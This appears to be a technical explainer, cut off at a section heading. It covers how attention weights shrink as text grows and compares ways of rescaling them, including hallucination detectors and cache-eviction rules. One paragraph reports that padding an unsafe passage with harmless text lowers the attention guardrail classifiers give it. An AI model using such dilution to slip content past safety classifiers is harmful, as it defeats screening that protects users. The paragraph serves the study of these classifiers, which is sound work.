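# Normalising attention weights across decoding steps in autoregressive language models

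## How attention weights arise at each decoding step and why they shrink

An autoregressive language model generates text one piece at a time, and each new piece depends on all the text before it. The model draws on that earlier text through attention, a mechanism that gives every earlier piece a number between 0 and 1, called an attention weight, and mixes information from the pieces in those proportions. Researchers use these weights to find out which parts of a user's request, or of the model's earlier text, influenced a given output.

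The weights at each step add up to 1 however long the text is, so the average weight shrinks as the text grows. A weight of 0.01 is average in a text of 100 tokens but ten times the average in a text of 1,000. Normalising attention weights across decoding steps means rescaling them so that weights from early and late steps can be compared. There are several ways to do this, and they can make different parts of the text look important.

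### From tokens to weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling et al., 2025) gives the example of "Libertarian", which a model may receive as "Liber" and "tarian". The user supplies the prompt, and the model adds the generated text to it. A decoding step is one pass of the model that produces one new token. This token joins the text, so the next step has one more token to draw on.

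Most current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. Every head produces its own set of attention weights at each decoding step, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 sets for each new token.

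A head turns each token into three vectors (lists of numbers): a query, a key and a value. To compute the weights for the current step, it takes the dot product of the latest token's query with the key of each token in the text. The dot product is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The head divides each product by the square root of the number of entries in the vectors, since vectors with more entries would otherwise give larger products. The result is the attention score, or logit.

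Scores can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax turns them into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

w(t, j) = exp(s(t, j)) / [exp(s(t, 1)) + exp(s(t, 2)) + … + exp(s(t, t))]

Here s(t, j) is the score that the token at position t computes for the token at position j. The latest token is at position t, so the step can see t tokens, including the latest. With a prompt of 100 tokens, t is 100 at the first decoding step and 101 at the next. The head's output is the sum of these tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its token's weight.

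The sum in the denominator stops at t because of the causal mask, which lets a token attend to itself and earlier tokens but not to later ones. Vaswani and colleagues implement the mask by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weights zero. The mask also saves computation. Because later tokens can't affect a token's key and value, the model computes them once and the software stores them in a key-value cache. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, describe how at each step the model computes a query only for the newest token and compares it with the keys of the whole prompt and everything generated so far.

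### Rows and columns

The attention weights form a triangle when each step's weights are written on a new line below the previous step's. The example text, "The old bridge is closed", has five tokens. The first three are the prompt, and the model wrote the last two. The table shows the weights of a head that spreads its attention evenly.

| Latest token | The | old | bridge | is | closed | Row sum |
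|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The (t = 1) | 1.00 | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| old (t = 2) | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – | – | 1 |
| bridge (t = 3) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | – | – | 1 |
| is (t = 4) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | 1 |
| closed (t = 5) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Column sum | 2.28 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 5 |

Each row holds the weights that one step assigns, and each column holds the weights that one token receives from the moment it enters the text. Dashes mark the pairs that the causal mask blocks. The rows for "The" and "old" come from processing the prompt and add no text. The row for "bridge" is the first decoding step, which produced "is", and the row for "closed" is the step that will produce the sixth token. Each further step adds a row at the bottom and a column on the right without changing the existing rows.

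Each row sums to 1 because the softmax divides by the row's total. The average weight in a row of t tokens is therefore 1/t, regardless of the model or the text. This is the uniform baseline, the weight each token would get if attention were perfectly even. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, point out that scores are normally close to zero before training, so an untrained head comes close to averaging all the tokens equally. Dividing a weight by the baseline gives its ratio to uniform. For example, a weight of 0.01 at t = 1,000 has a ratio of 10.

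Some architectures need a correction to the 1/t baseline. A head with a sliding window sees only the most recent tokens, up to a fixed number, so once the window is full, the baseline stays at one over the window's length. Other models add a learned constant to the softmax denominator, which makes the weights on the tokens sum to less than 1, as *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) notes.

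Columns, unlike rows, need not sum to 1, and they differ in length. In a text of T tokens, the column of token j has T − j + 1 entries, so the first token has T entries and the last has one. In the table, "The" receives more than eleven times as much total attention as "closed", although the head weights all available tokens equally at each step. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (Lian, 2026) gives the general rule that, under uniform attention, the sum of column j after t rows is about the natural logarithm of t/j. In a text of 1,000 tokens, that is 4.6 for the tenth token and 0.7 for the five-hundredth.

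A token's exposure is the number of decoding steps at which the model could attend to it. This differs slightly from the length of the token's column, because the rows that process the prompt are not decoding steps. If a model receives 100 tokens and writes 900, every prompt token has an exposure of 900, the first generated token has 899, and the last has none because generation ends there. The opening tokens are also the only ones that every later token can attend to. *FocuSFT* (2026) gives this as the reason they often become attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large weight despite carrying little content.

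### Why a share falls

Most claims about attention over time concern a group of tokens, such as the prompt or one instruction in it. The group's share is the summed weight that one step gives to it. Write S_P for the sum of exp(score) over the prompt tokens and S_rest for the same sum over every other visible token. Then:

share of the prompt = S_P / (S_P + S_rest)

The exponential of any score is positive, so every new token increases S_rest. If the existing scores stay the same, the prompt's share of attention must fall. If all scores are equal, that share is the number of prompt tokens divided by t, so a 100-token prompt has a share of 50% at t = 200, 10% at t = 1,000 and 1% at t = 10,000.

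Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LaPA²*, prove a version of this for prefixes, the short texts or learned vectors that developers place ahead of a prompt to steer a model's tone or topic. They also show that the prefix's share falls roughly as 1/t even when scores are unequal, as long as the average exponentiated score of the prefix tokens never exceeds a constant multiple of the average for the other tokens. Curves of that form fitted their own measurements closely, though measured attention does not always follow 1/t.

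A high score delays the decline in a token's attention weight but doesn't prevent it. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) gives the weight of a single target token among L visible tokens as 1/(1 + (L − 1)r), where r is the average of exp(other token's score minus target's score) over the other tokens. If the target's score is 5 points higher than every other token's, r is about 0.0067. Its weight is then 60% among 100 tokens, 13% among 1,000 and 1.5% among 10,000.

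*AdaRoPE* (2026) states that the mass on any single token "inevitably decreases" as the context grows, which is true if scores are fixed. In a running model, however, each step brings a new query, and a token's weight can jump from one step to the next if the new query matches its key. Over very long texts, weights must still become small if scores are bounded. Lian shows that if no score lies further than B from zero, every weight over t tokens lies between e^(−2B)/t and e^(2B)/t. With B = 3, the upper limit is about 403/t, which is no constraint at t = 400 but caps every weight at about 0.4% at t = 100,000. Scores are bounded in models that normalise the input to each attention layer, unless the model also applies a penalty that grows without limit with distance.

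So a falling curve for the prompt has three possible causes: more competing tokens, lower scores for the prompt, or higher scores elsewhere. To pull them apart, it helps to write each sum as a count times an average. Let n_P and n_rest be the numbers of tokens in the two groups, and m_P and m_rest their average exponentiated scores. The odds of the prompt, its share divided by the share of everything else, are then:

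odds = (n_P / n_rest) × (m_P / m_rest)

Park, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *SharpDraft*, derive the same identity in logarithms for a step's highest-scoring tokens. One part of it depends only on how many competitors there are, the other only on the contrast between the scores of the two groups. Doubling the competitors at a fixed contrast halves the odds. So does halving m_P, and so does doubling m_rest, as this example with a prompt of 100 tokens shows:

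| Situation | Other tokens | m_P | m_rest | Odds | Share of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| More competitors | 200 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Lower scores for the prompt | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Higher scores elsewhere | 100 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |

The word "dilution" is best kept for the part of the fall caused by the growing number of competitors. Yang and colleagues use it more loosely, for any steady decline in a fixed prefix's share as the text gets longer. The narrower sense is useful because the share and the contrast can move in opposite directions. Suppose that a prompt of 100 tokens has a share of 60% at t = 200 and 20% at t = 1,000. The odds fell from 1.5 to 0.25, a factor of 6, while the competitors grew from 100 to 900, a factor of 9. The contrast therefore rose by half, which means that the average prompt token gained weight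 relative to the average competitor even though the raw curve shows the prompt's share falling.

The identity is exact, but it does not explain why the contrast changes. Park and colleagues found that attention on the 32 highest-scoring tokens declined over long generations in three small drafting models, which propose tokens for a larger model to check. They do not attribute this to the growing number of tokens alone, since the content, the positions and the membership of the top 32 also changed. Because the averages are of exponentials, one token with a very high score can supply nearly all of m_P, so a strong contrast for "the prompt" may be due to a single token, such as a comma.

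We cannot tell from the weights in a single row whether the prompt's scores went down or all the other scores went up, so these two cases are harder to distinguish than the table suggests. Adding the same number to every score in a row multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax fraction by the same factor, which leaves the weights unchanged. Kamoda and colleagues conclude from this that the key bias, a set of learned parameters in the early OpenAI model GPT-2, has no effect because it only adds such a constant.

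ALiBi, for example, represents word order by subtracting from each score m times the distance between the two tokens, so a prompt token's score falls by m at each decoding step. For a current token at position t and an earlier token at position j, the penalty m(t − j) equals mt − mj. The mt term is the same for the whole row and drops out, which leaves a bonus of mj that grows with a token's position. The same weights can therefore be described as lower scores for the prompt or higher scores for newer tokens, and an analyst can recover only the differences between scores from them.

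*LongGuard* (2026) shows that greater length alone does not reduce a passage's share of attention. The researchers tested guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen text for unsafe content, and measured the attention that each model's deciding token gave to an unsafe passage. The passage's share fell as they added harmless text around it. When they repeated the unsafe passage instead, its share was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250. In the formula, the repetitions increased n_P along with the total length.

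### Weight ratios within a row

One quantity escapes dilution altogether. Dividing one weight in a row by another cancels the total that both share:

w(t, i) / w(t, j) = exp(s(t, i) − s(t, j))

The ratio between two tokens' attention weights depends only on the difference between their scores. For example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first has 2.7 times the weight of the second. If a fourth token with a score of 1 is added, the weights become 0.53, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.20. Each of the original weights drops by about a fifth, but the first token still has 2.7 times the weight of the second.

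This holds as long as the query and the keys stay fixed. Because of the causal mask, text added at the end does not change the earlier keys. Text inserted nearer the beginning, such as a longer system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message), can change the keys of everything after it. The query changes at every decoding step, so the ratio between two prompt tokens may well differ between t = 200 and t = 201. That difference comes from the scores of those two tokens, not from the number of other tokens.

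### Access to the weights

An analyst has to see the attention weights to do any of this. Companies that offer a model only as an online service return its text, and sometimes token probabilities, but not the attention weights. The analyst therefore needs a model whose internals are open. Even such a model does not return its attention weights by default. In the software library of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the user has to request them with a setting. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* describes the result as one array per layer, with an entry for every head and every pair of positions. For a text of 10,000 tokens and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the arrays hold about 100 billion entries in total.

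Storing the full matrix also makes basic attention slow, as Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains. Most current software avoids this with FlashAttention, which *GatedFWA* (2025) describes as the default. FlashAttention works through the matrix in small blocks in the processor's fast memory, multiplies each block by the values and discards the weights. The head's output is still exact, but no weights remain for an analyst to read.

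Researchers can use the slower method or write a special program. *OrigaMI* (2026), a system for running interpretability tools on a model while it serves users, uses a special program that can export only the weights above a chosen threshold. This keeps the output small because each row sums to 1, so no more than 100 of its weights can exceed 0.01. But a fixed threshold becomes stricter relative to the average weight as t grows. At t = 50, a token with average weight passes a threshold of 0.01, while at t = 10,000 a token needs more than 100 times the average weight to pass.

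## Rescaling each decoding step so that steps can be compared

The simplest way to compare decoding steps is to rescale each step's attention weights separately, using only those weights and the number of tokens they cover. The formulas for this hold different quantities constant, so a curve plotted across steps can rise under one formula and fall under another.

Two hypothetical heads illustrate this. Both have a prompt of 100 tokens and spread their weight evenly within the prompt and evenly within the generated text. Head A always gives each prompt token three times the weight of each generated token. Head B always gives the prompt a total weight of 0.2. None of the usual measures stays constant across decoding steps for both heads, even though each head follows a fixed rule throughout.

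### The raw share and the multiplied weight

The raw share is a group's uncorrected share. *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) adds up the weights that each head gives to a supplied passage and uses the sums to detect hallucinations, here meaning statements that conflict with the passage or lack support in it. The raw share is easy to interpret but subject to dilution. Head A's share for the prompt falls from 0.75 after 100 generated tokens to 0.25 after 900, although its preference for prompt tokens stays the same.

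Dilution does not distort comparisons between attention rows that cover the same text. In *HIPO*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models to prioritise a developer's system prompt over the user's requests, then compared one model's attention before and after training at the last token of the prompt. Over 200 prompts, the system prompt's average share rose from 0.822 to 0.827 and the user prompt's fell from 0.099 to 0.095. Both versions of the model processed the same tokens, so length cannot explain these small shifts. Length may explain part of the gap between 0.82 and 0.10, because the shares are not adjusted for the length of each prompt. The researchers also kept only the heads with the most distant attention, which favours the system prompt because it comes first.

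For rows of different lengths, the most direct correction is to multiply each weight by the number of visible tokens:

r(t, j) = t × w(t, j)

Multiplying a weight by t, the number of tokens the model can attend to at that step, gives its ratio to a uniform weight, so a value of 1 means an average weight at any step. For a group of tokens, the ratio is the group's share of attention multiplied by t and divided by the number of tokens in the group. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024) used this rescaling in *BatchEval*, where a language model grades several texts in one prompt. They mapped what Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, attended to as it wrote the grades, and needed to show tokens from very different positions on one colour scale. They therefore multiplied each weight in row x by x, then averaged over all pairs of tokens in two stretches of text, such as a grade and the grading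 criterion. From the maps of the first and last layers, they concluded that shallow layers draw on the analyses and grades already written, while deep layers draw on the criterion and on comparisons between the texts.

They multiply the weights because the expected weight in row x is 1/x. The row's average is exactly 1/x, but a particular token's expected weight is 1/x only if position makes no difference to attention, and it often does. A head that attends mainly to the last few tokens may give them the same weights at t = 100 and at t = 1,000, and the multiplication turns those constant weights into a tenfold rise.

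The ratio to uniform also has an upper limit that rises as the text grows. A share cannot exceed 1, so the ratio for a 100-token prompt cannot exceed t/100, which is 2 at t = 200 and 10 at t = 1,000. At the first decoding step the prompt is the whole text, so its ratio is exactly 1 whatever the head does. Head A's ratio rises from 1.5 at t = 200 to 2.5 at t = 1,000, and approaches 3 as the text grows further, because the formula compares the prompt tokens with an average that includes them. They make up half the row at t = 200 but only a tenth at t = 1,000, so they pull the average up less. The raw share, computed from the same weights, falls by two-thirds between those steps while the ratio to uniform rises by two-thirds.

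To make decoding steps comparable, each attention weight must be multiplied by the number of tokens in the softmax at that step. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, instead multiply each weight by its row number i before averaging the weights that a token receives from later steps. Their i counts only output tokens, not those in the source document, which averages 723 tokens in their summarisation data. Because the softmax also includes the source tokens, a head that attends evenly to all tokens gives each one a weight of about 0.0014 at the tenth output token and 0.0012 at the 136th, the average length of a summary. Multiplying by i changes these weights to 0.014 and 0.16.

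To account for dilution, Matys and colleagues propose letting their classifier learn the correction from one additional input, the passage's length as a fraction of the total length at each step. The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a learned number and adds up the results, so it can subtract a multiple of the length fraction from the shares but cannot divide a share by the fraction. In the simplest case, it recovers the excess share, which is the share minus what evenly spread attention would give. For Head A, the excess share falls from 0.25 to 0.15.

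The length input also indicates how far the response has progressed. If errors are more common late in a response, the classifier can predict some of them from length alone. Matys and colleagues report no comparison of the classifier with and without this input, so its contribution is unknown.

### The average prompt token against the average generated token

A different approach is to leave the overall average out of it and compare the two groups per token. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, define the lookback ratio of a head at one step as:

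lookback ratio = mean weight per prompt token / (mean weight per prompt token + mean weight per generated token)

A value of 0.5 means that the average prompt token and the average generated token get the same weight. The ratio equals m_P / (m_P + m_rest), where m_P and m_rest are the average exponentiated scores of the prompt tokens and the generated tokens. It is the share the prompt would have if both groups had the same number of tokens. For Head A this is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, at every step.

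The lookback ratio fails on Head B because it rises even though the prompt's share of attention stays at 0.2. After 10 generated tokens, the mean weight is 0.2/100 = 0.002 for a prompt token and 0.8/10 = 0.08 for a generated one, so the ratio is 0.024. After 1,000 generated tokens, the generated text's share of 0.8 is spread over a hundred times as many tokens, so the mean weight of a generated token falls to 0.0008 and the ratio rises to 0.71. On a plot, this rise looks like the model returning to its prompt.

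Head B is less artificial than it looks. A head that always gives 0.2 of its attention to the first token of the prompt and 0.8 to the five most recent tokens produces the same lookback ratios, because the ratio doesn't depend on how attention is distributed within the prompt or within the generated text. Each older generated token that receives no attention lowers the mean for generated text and so raises the ratio.

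The lookback ratio is undefined at the first decoding step because there are no generated tokens to average. At the second step, the average for generated text is a single weight, the latest token's attention to itself. Curves of the ratio are therefore least reliable at the beginning.

Equal steps on the scale also have unequal meanings. A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 means that the contrast m_P / m_rest grew by 22%, whereas a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 means that it more than doubled, from 9 to 19. The log-odds per token avoids this by taking the natural logarithm of the contrast:

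ln(m_P / m_rest) = ln(share / (1 − share)) − ln(n_P / n_rest)

A value of zero means equal weight per token, and each doubling of the contrast adds 0.69. The formula carries the same information as the lookback ratio, so it too is constant for Head A, at 1.10, and misleading for Head B, where it climbs from −3.69 to 0.92. It is also unreliable when a head gives almost no weight to one group, because the logarithm then depends on tiny weights that the computer may have rounded. If those weights round to zero, the logarithm is infinite.

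### Entropy, ranks and z-scores

Some measures describe a whole row without splitting it into prompt and generated text. Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weight. It is 0 when one token takes all the weight and ln t when all t tokens share it equally. Since this maximum grows with the text, Ogasa and Arase divide by it:

normalised entropy = −[w(t, 1) ln w(t, 1) + … + w(t, t) ln w(t, t)] / ln t

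The result lies between 0 and 1 for a complete row and is undefined at t = 1, where ln t is zero. Ogasa and Arase use it as a sign of how broadly a model drew on earlier text, because they think a model that focuses too narrowly may overlook important information.

Dividing entropy by ln t puts rows on the same range but does not make them comparable in every sense. A head that always spreads its weight evenly over 10 tokens has a normalised entropy of 0.50 at t = 100, 0.33 at t = 1,000 and 0.25 at t = 10,000. For a head that always spreads its weight evenly over a tenth of the text, the value rises from 0.50 to 0.67 to 0.75 over the same steps. The value stays constant for a head that covers the square root of the available tokens, such as 10 out of 100 and 100 out of 10,000, but few analysts would define unchanged focus that way. Plain entropy is constant when the number of tokens is fixed,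 and ln t − entropy is constant when the fraction is fixed, so either may suit a given question better.

Matys and colleagues test an entropy measure that needs no division by ln t. They take the attention weights on the passage and append one entry for all the remaining weight. Every step then has the same number of entries, and therefore the same maximum entropy. Dilution still affects the result, because the appended entry grows as the rest of the text gets longer.

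Ranks discard the size of the weights and keep only their order. The softmax preserves order, so a token's rank by weight is also its rank by score. A prompt token that stays third in its row has rank 3 at t = 100 and at t = 1,000, even if dilution has cut its weight tenfold. Dividing the rank by t moves the same token from the top 3% to the top 0.3%. Neither version distinguishes a top token that holds 90% of the weight from one that barely exceeds the average.

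A z-score expresses how far a weight lies above the row's average, in standard deviations:

z(t, j) = (w(t, j) − 1/t) / standard deviation of the weights in row t

Z-scores work best for data that cluster around their average. In many attention rows, a few tokens have large weights and the rest have almost none. If one of t tokens has a higher weight than the others, which are all tied, its z-score is the square root of t − 1, regardless of its weight. A weight of 1 and a weight of 0.02 therefore both have a z-score of 10 among 101 tokens and 100 among 10,001 tokens. Taking logarithms of the weights first gives the z-scores of the underlying attention scores, because the two differ only by a constant within a row. This reduces the influence of a few large weights, though every new token still shifts the average and the standard deviation.

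### What each measure holds constant

The table applies the measures to the two heads, both with a prompt of 100 tokens.

| Measure | Head A, 100 generated tokens | Head A, 900 generated tokens | Head B, 10 generated tokens | Head B, 1,000 generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw share of the prompt | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ratio to uniform | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| Excess share | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.71 | 0.11 |
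| Lookback ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.024 | 0.71 |
| Log-odds per token | 1.10 | 1.10 | −3.69 | 0.92 |
| z-score of a prompt token | 1.0 | 3.0 | −0.32 | 3.2 |
| Normalised entropy of the row | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

These measures use different baselines, so the right one depends on the question. The raw share stays constant when the prompt's total weight is fixed, while the lookback ratio and the log-odds stay constant when the preference per token is fixed. The ratio to uniform compares the prompt with an average that includes the prompt. The raw share is the right measure of how much of a head's weight went to the prompt at step 1,000, and it should include dilution because the prompt did receive less. The log-odds are better for testing whether the head still gives more weight to a prompt token than to a generated one. The choice matters just as much for curves of attention to an image,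 because the number of image tokens stays fixed while the answer grows.

If a paper reports the raw share and the number of tokens in each of the two groups, readers can calculate the ratio to uniform, the excess share, the lookback ratio and the log-odds. They cannot calculate entropy, ranks or z-scores from these numbers, because those measures depend on how the weight is spread within each group.

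### A hallucination detector built on the lookback ratio

The best-known use of row-wise rescaling is the detector for which Chuang and colleagues devised the lookback ratio. It targets cases where a model has the correct facts in its prompt but writes something they don't support. The researchers had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat (2023) summarise 1,000 news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset and answer 2,655 questions from Natural Questions using supplied documents. GPT-4o then marked the unsupported spans and judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers to be correct. In a check of 70 summaries, its annotations were consistent with human judgement 97% of the time.

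LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads, so each decoding step gives 1,024 lookback ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a span of text and trained a logistic regression to predict from these averages whether the span was factual. In the easier of two tests, they used GPT-4o's annotations to cut the text into spans that were either entirely factual or entirely hallucinated. In the harder test, they cut it into windows of eight tokens and counted a window as hallucinated if it contained any hallucinated content.

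They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random factual span above a random hallucinated one. Guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. The table shows their results; those for hidden states are from layer 28.

| Training task and test task | Marked spans: lookback ratios | Marked spans: hidden states | Eight-token windows: lookback ratios | Eight-token windows: hidden states |
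|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, same task | 0.912 | 0.914 | 0.871 | 0.973 |
| Question answering to summarisation | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Summarisation, same task | 0.888 | 0.833 | 0.853 | 0.952 |
| Summarisation to question answering | 0.820 | 0.847 | 0.660 | 0.588 |

With marked spans, the lookback ratios transfer well to a new task, though the hidden states do slightly better in one direction. Both classifiers lose much of their accuracy on a new task when they use windows, but the lookback ratios lose less. The window results matter more in practice because a detector that runs while a model generates text has no marked spans.

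Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to steer the model. The model repeatedly wrote eight candidate continuations of eight tokens each, and the software kept the one with the highest predicted chance of being factual. They tested this on 1,000 articles from XSum, a different news dataset, using a classifier trained only on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries. GPT-4o judged 49.0% of the summaries correct under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and 58.6% with the detector. Classifiers based on hidden states reached only 47.5% to 48.9% with the same procedure, so choosing among eight candidates was not enough by itself. A text classifier that checks whether a document supports a statement did about as well as the lookback ratios, at 59.0%, but it was trained on about 731,000 examples. On Natural Questions, the lookback detector raised accuracy from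 71.2% to 74.2%, and the hidden-state classifiers reached 73.0% to 73.9%.

The detector also worked on a larger model, though with some loss of performance. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat has 1,600 heads, so Chuang and colleagues fitted a linear map from its lookback ratios to those of the smaller model and reused the existing classifier. On marked spans, the reused classifier's AUROC across tasks was 0.735 and 0.782, compared with 0.840 and 0.843 for classifiers trained on the larger model. Guided decoding with the reused classifier raised the larger model's score on XSum summaries by 3.2 percentage points, from 52.9%.

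In the learned coefficients, a higher lookback ratio went with factual text for some heads, but a lower one did for others, which complicates the common idea that a model hallucinates when it stops attending to its prompt. In transfer from question answering to summarisation, the 100 heads with the most positive coefficients alone reached an AUROC of 0.754, and the 100 with the most negative reached 0.744. The 100 heads with the largest coefficients of either sign reached 0.828, close to the 0.853 of all heads together. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the negative heads help keep the generated text consistent with itself. If so, averaging over all heads would mix two opposing signals.

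The experiments show that lookback ratios contain useful information, but not that they are the best way to scale attention. The experiments compare them with hidden states and text classifiers, not with raw shares or ratios to uniform from the same heads. Another possible confound is that lookback ratios in heads like head B rise as the response gets longer, so a classifier can use them to estimate how far along the response is.

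### Later tests on other tasks and models

Matys and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison. Working with the same LLaMA-2 model, they retrained the lookback classifier on their own prompts, using the script that Chuang and colleagues had published, and set it against AggTruth's raw shares. Besides the three datasets already mentioned, they used HotpotQA, another set of questions with supporting passages. These are the AUROC values:

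| Training data | Test data | Lookback ratio, retrained | AggTruth, raw share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 0.752 | 0.723 |
| Natural Questions | XSum | 0.643 | 0.670 |
| Natural Questions | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.681 | 0.710 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | 0.700 | 0.706 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | HotpotQA | 0.523 | 0.724 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Natural Questions | 0.521 | 0.660 |

A lookback classifier trained on summaries did hardly better than guessing on questions. Chuang and colleagues had reported a score of 0.660 for this transfer, using eight-token windows. Matys and colleagues also ran Chuang and colleagues' published classifiers, which scored 0.506 on both question datasets, no better than the retrained classifier.

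This is a serious replication failure, but it does not establish that raw shares are the better scale. AggTruth counts only the weight on the passage, whereas the lookback ratio averages over the whole prompt, including the system prompt and the question. AggTruth also has the length input, and it describes each token by the weights from the following step, when that token supplies the query. Any of these differences could be responsible, as could the lookback ratio's dependence on length. If the summaries and the answers differ in length, a classifier trained on one will receive values unlike those in its training data when applied to the other. Matys and colleagues do not test this explanation.

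Selecting heads accounts for some of AggTruth's advantage on summaries, but not on questions. With all 1,024 heads, the raw shares still scored 0.722 on HotpotQA and 0.660 on Natural Questions after training on summaries. After training on questions, using all heads lowered the score on XSum from 0.670 to 0.582, below the lookback classifier's 0.643. Matys and colleagues also chose which selection method to report by its results on the test sets, which biases the comparison in AggTruth's favour.

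The tests of AggTruth on three newer models from 2024 left out the lookback classifier because its code was hard to adapt. Ogasa and Arase ran the classifier on newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it did very poorly. The task was to find the individual hallucinated tokens in RAGTruth, a collection of annotated responses. They scored detectors by F1, which combines the fraction of flagged tokens that are hallucinated with the fraction of hallucinated tokens that are flagged, on a scale from 0 to 100. The lookback classifier scored between 0 and 20.5. Their own detector, which combines normalised entropy with two measures of the attention a token receives, scored between 42.7 and 56.3 on Llama-3 with raw weights. They report no result for normalised entropy alone.

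Ogasa and Arase found that the lookback classifier had overfitted to the majority class and labelled nearly every token as factual. Only about 3% to 5% of the tokens in their test data were hallucinated. The lookback ratios could still rank tokens fairly well despite an F1 near zero, because F1 depends on the classification threshold, while AUROC depends only on the ranking. The responses in RAGTruth also came from other models, so the weights describe how Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 process a finished text rather than how the original model wrote it.

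Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, where they tested an adapted lookback ratio on four models from 2024 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They divided the text into four segments: the system prompt, the question, the short cue that precedes the answer, and the answer so far. For each head, they computed the mean attention weight per token in each segment and divided it by the sum of the four means. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens therefore scores 0.25 on every segment, and a cue of a few tokens counts as much as a long question.

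Averaged over four question datasets, their classifiers reached a macro F1 of 70.4 to 75.0, depending on the model, compared with 72.8 to 74.9 for classifiers based on hidden states. Macro F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for factual and hallucinated responses. Mi and colleagues then trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth, using Llama-3.1-8B. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the lookback classifier scored 74.1, slightly above the 71.7 it reached when trained on TriviaQA itself. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, its score fell from 72.7 to 60.1. The models answered from memory and had no document to be faithful to, so this is not a replication of the original detector.

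## Adding up the attention a token receives over time

The measures so far describe one decoding step at a time. The obvious way to measure how much later steps have attended to a single token is to add up the attention weights in its column.

Programs that save memory use such sums the most. The key-value cache grows with every token and can become larger than the model. *AhaKV* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of LLaMA-2-7B, which needs 128 GB of cache to process eight texts of 32,000 tokens at once. One remedy is eviction, in which the program keeps the keys and values of a set number of tokens, called the budget, and deletes the rest. Later steps cannot attend to a deleted token, so the program has to predict which tokens they will need. Most methods base this prediction on the attention each token has received so far.

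### The accumulated sum and its bias

In *H2O* (2023), Zhang, Sheng and colleagues introduced the rule that many later methods start from. It scores the token at position j by the sum of its column up to the latest position T:

A(j) = w(j, j) + w(j + 1, j) + … + w(T, j)

The program keeps the tokens with the highest sums. It also keeps the most recent tokens, whatever their sums, because they have had little time to receive attention. *ZipCache* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a setting in which each group makes up 20% of the text.

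As the table for the five-token text showed, column sums favour early tokens even when the head spreads its attention evenly. In a 1,000-token text with even attention, the first token receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.49. The 500th token receives about 0.69 and the last one 0.001. A program that kept the half of the tokens with the highest column sums would keep exactly the first 500.

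According to He and colleagues, early tokens have larger sums because their columns are longer and the additional weights come from short rows, where the average weight is large. In the text of 1,000 tokens, the first 24 rows supply half of the first token's total. The first row alone supplies 1, because the first token can attend only to itself. For any head and any text, the first token's sum is therefore at least 1, while the last token's sum cannot exceed 1 because it is a single weight.

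Gu and colleagues prove that the expected sum falls with position, assuming that the entries of the queries and keys are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. No position then has an advantage within a row, so every weight in row t has the same expected value, 1/t. Tokens j and j + 1 have equal expected weights in every row from j + 1 onwards, but token j also receives attention in row j, so its expected sum is higher by 1/j. This gap is 0.5 between the second and third tokens but only 0.002 between the 500th and 501st, so the expected sum falls steeply at the beginning of a text and is almost flat later on.

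The proof does not account for the positional preferences of trained heads. For one head of LLaMA-2 and a text of 3,600 tokens, Gu and colleagues found that the accumulated sums did fall with position and that H2O evicted a disproportionate number of tokens after position 1,500. Some of that fall may reflect real use of the opening, which cannot be distinguished from the bias using the sums alone. An example from He and colleagues shows the practical risk more clearly. They gave LLaMA-3-8B a prompt from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The prompt ended with the question the model had to solve, but the tokens of that question were unimportant when judged by accumulated sum.

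### Correcting for exposure and row length

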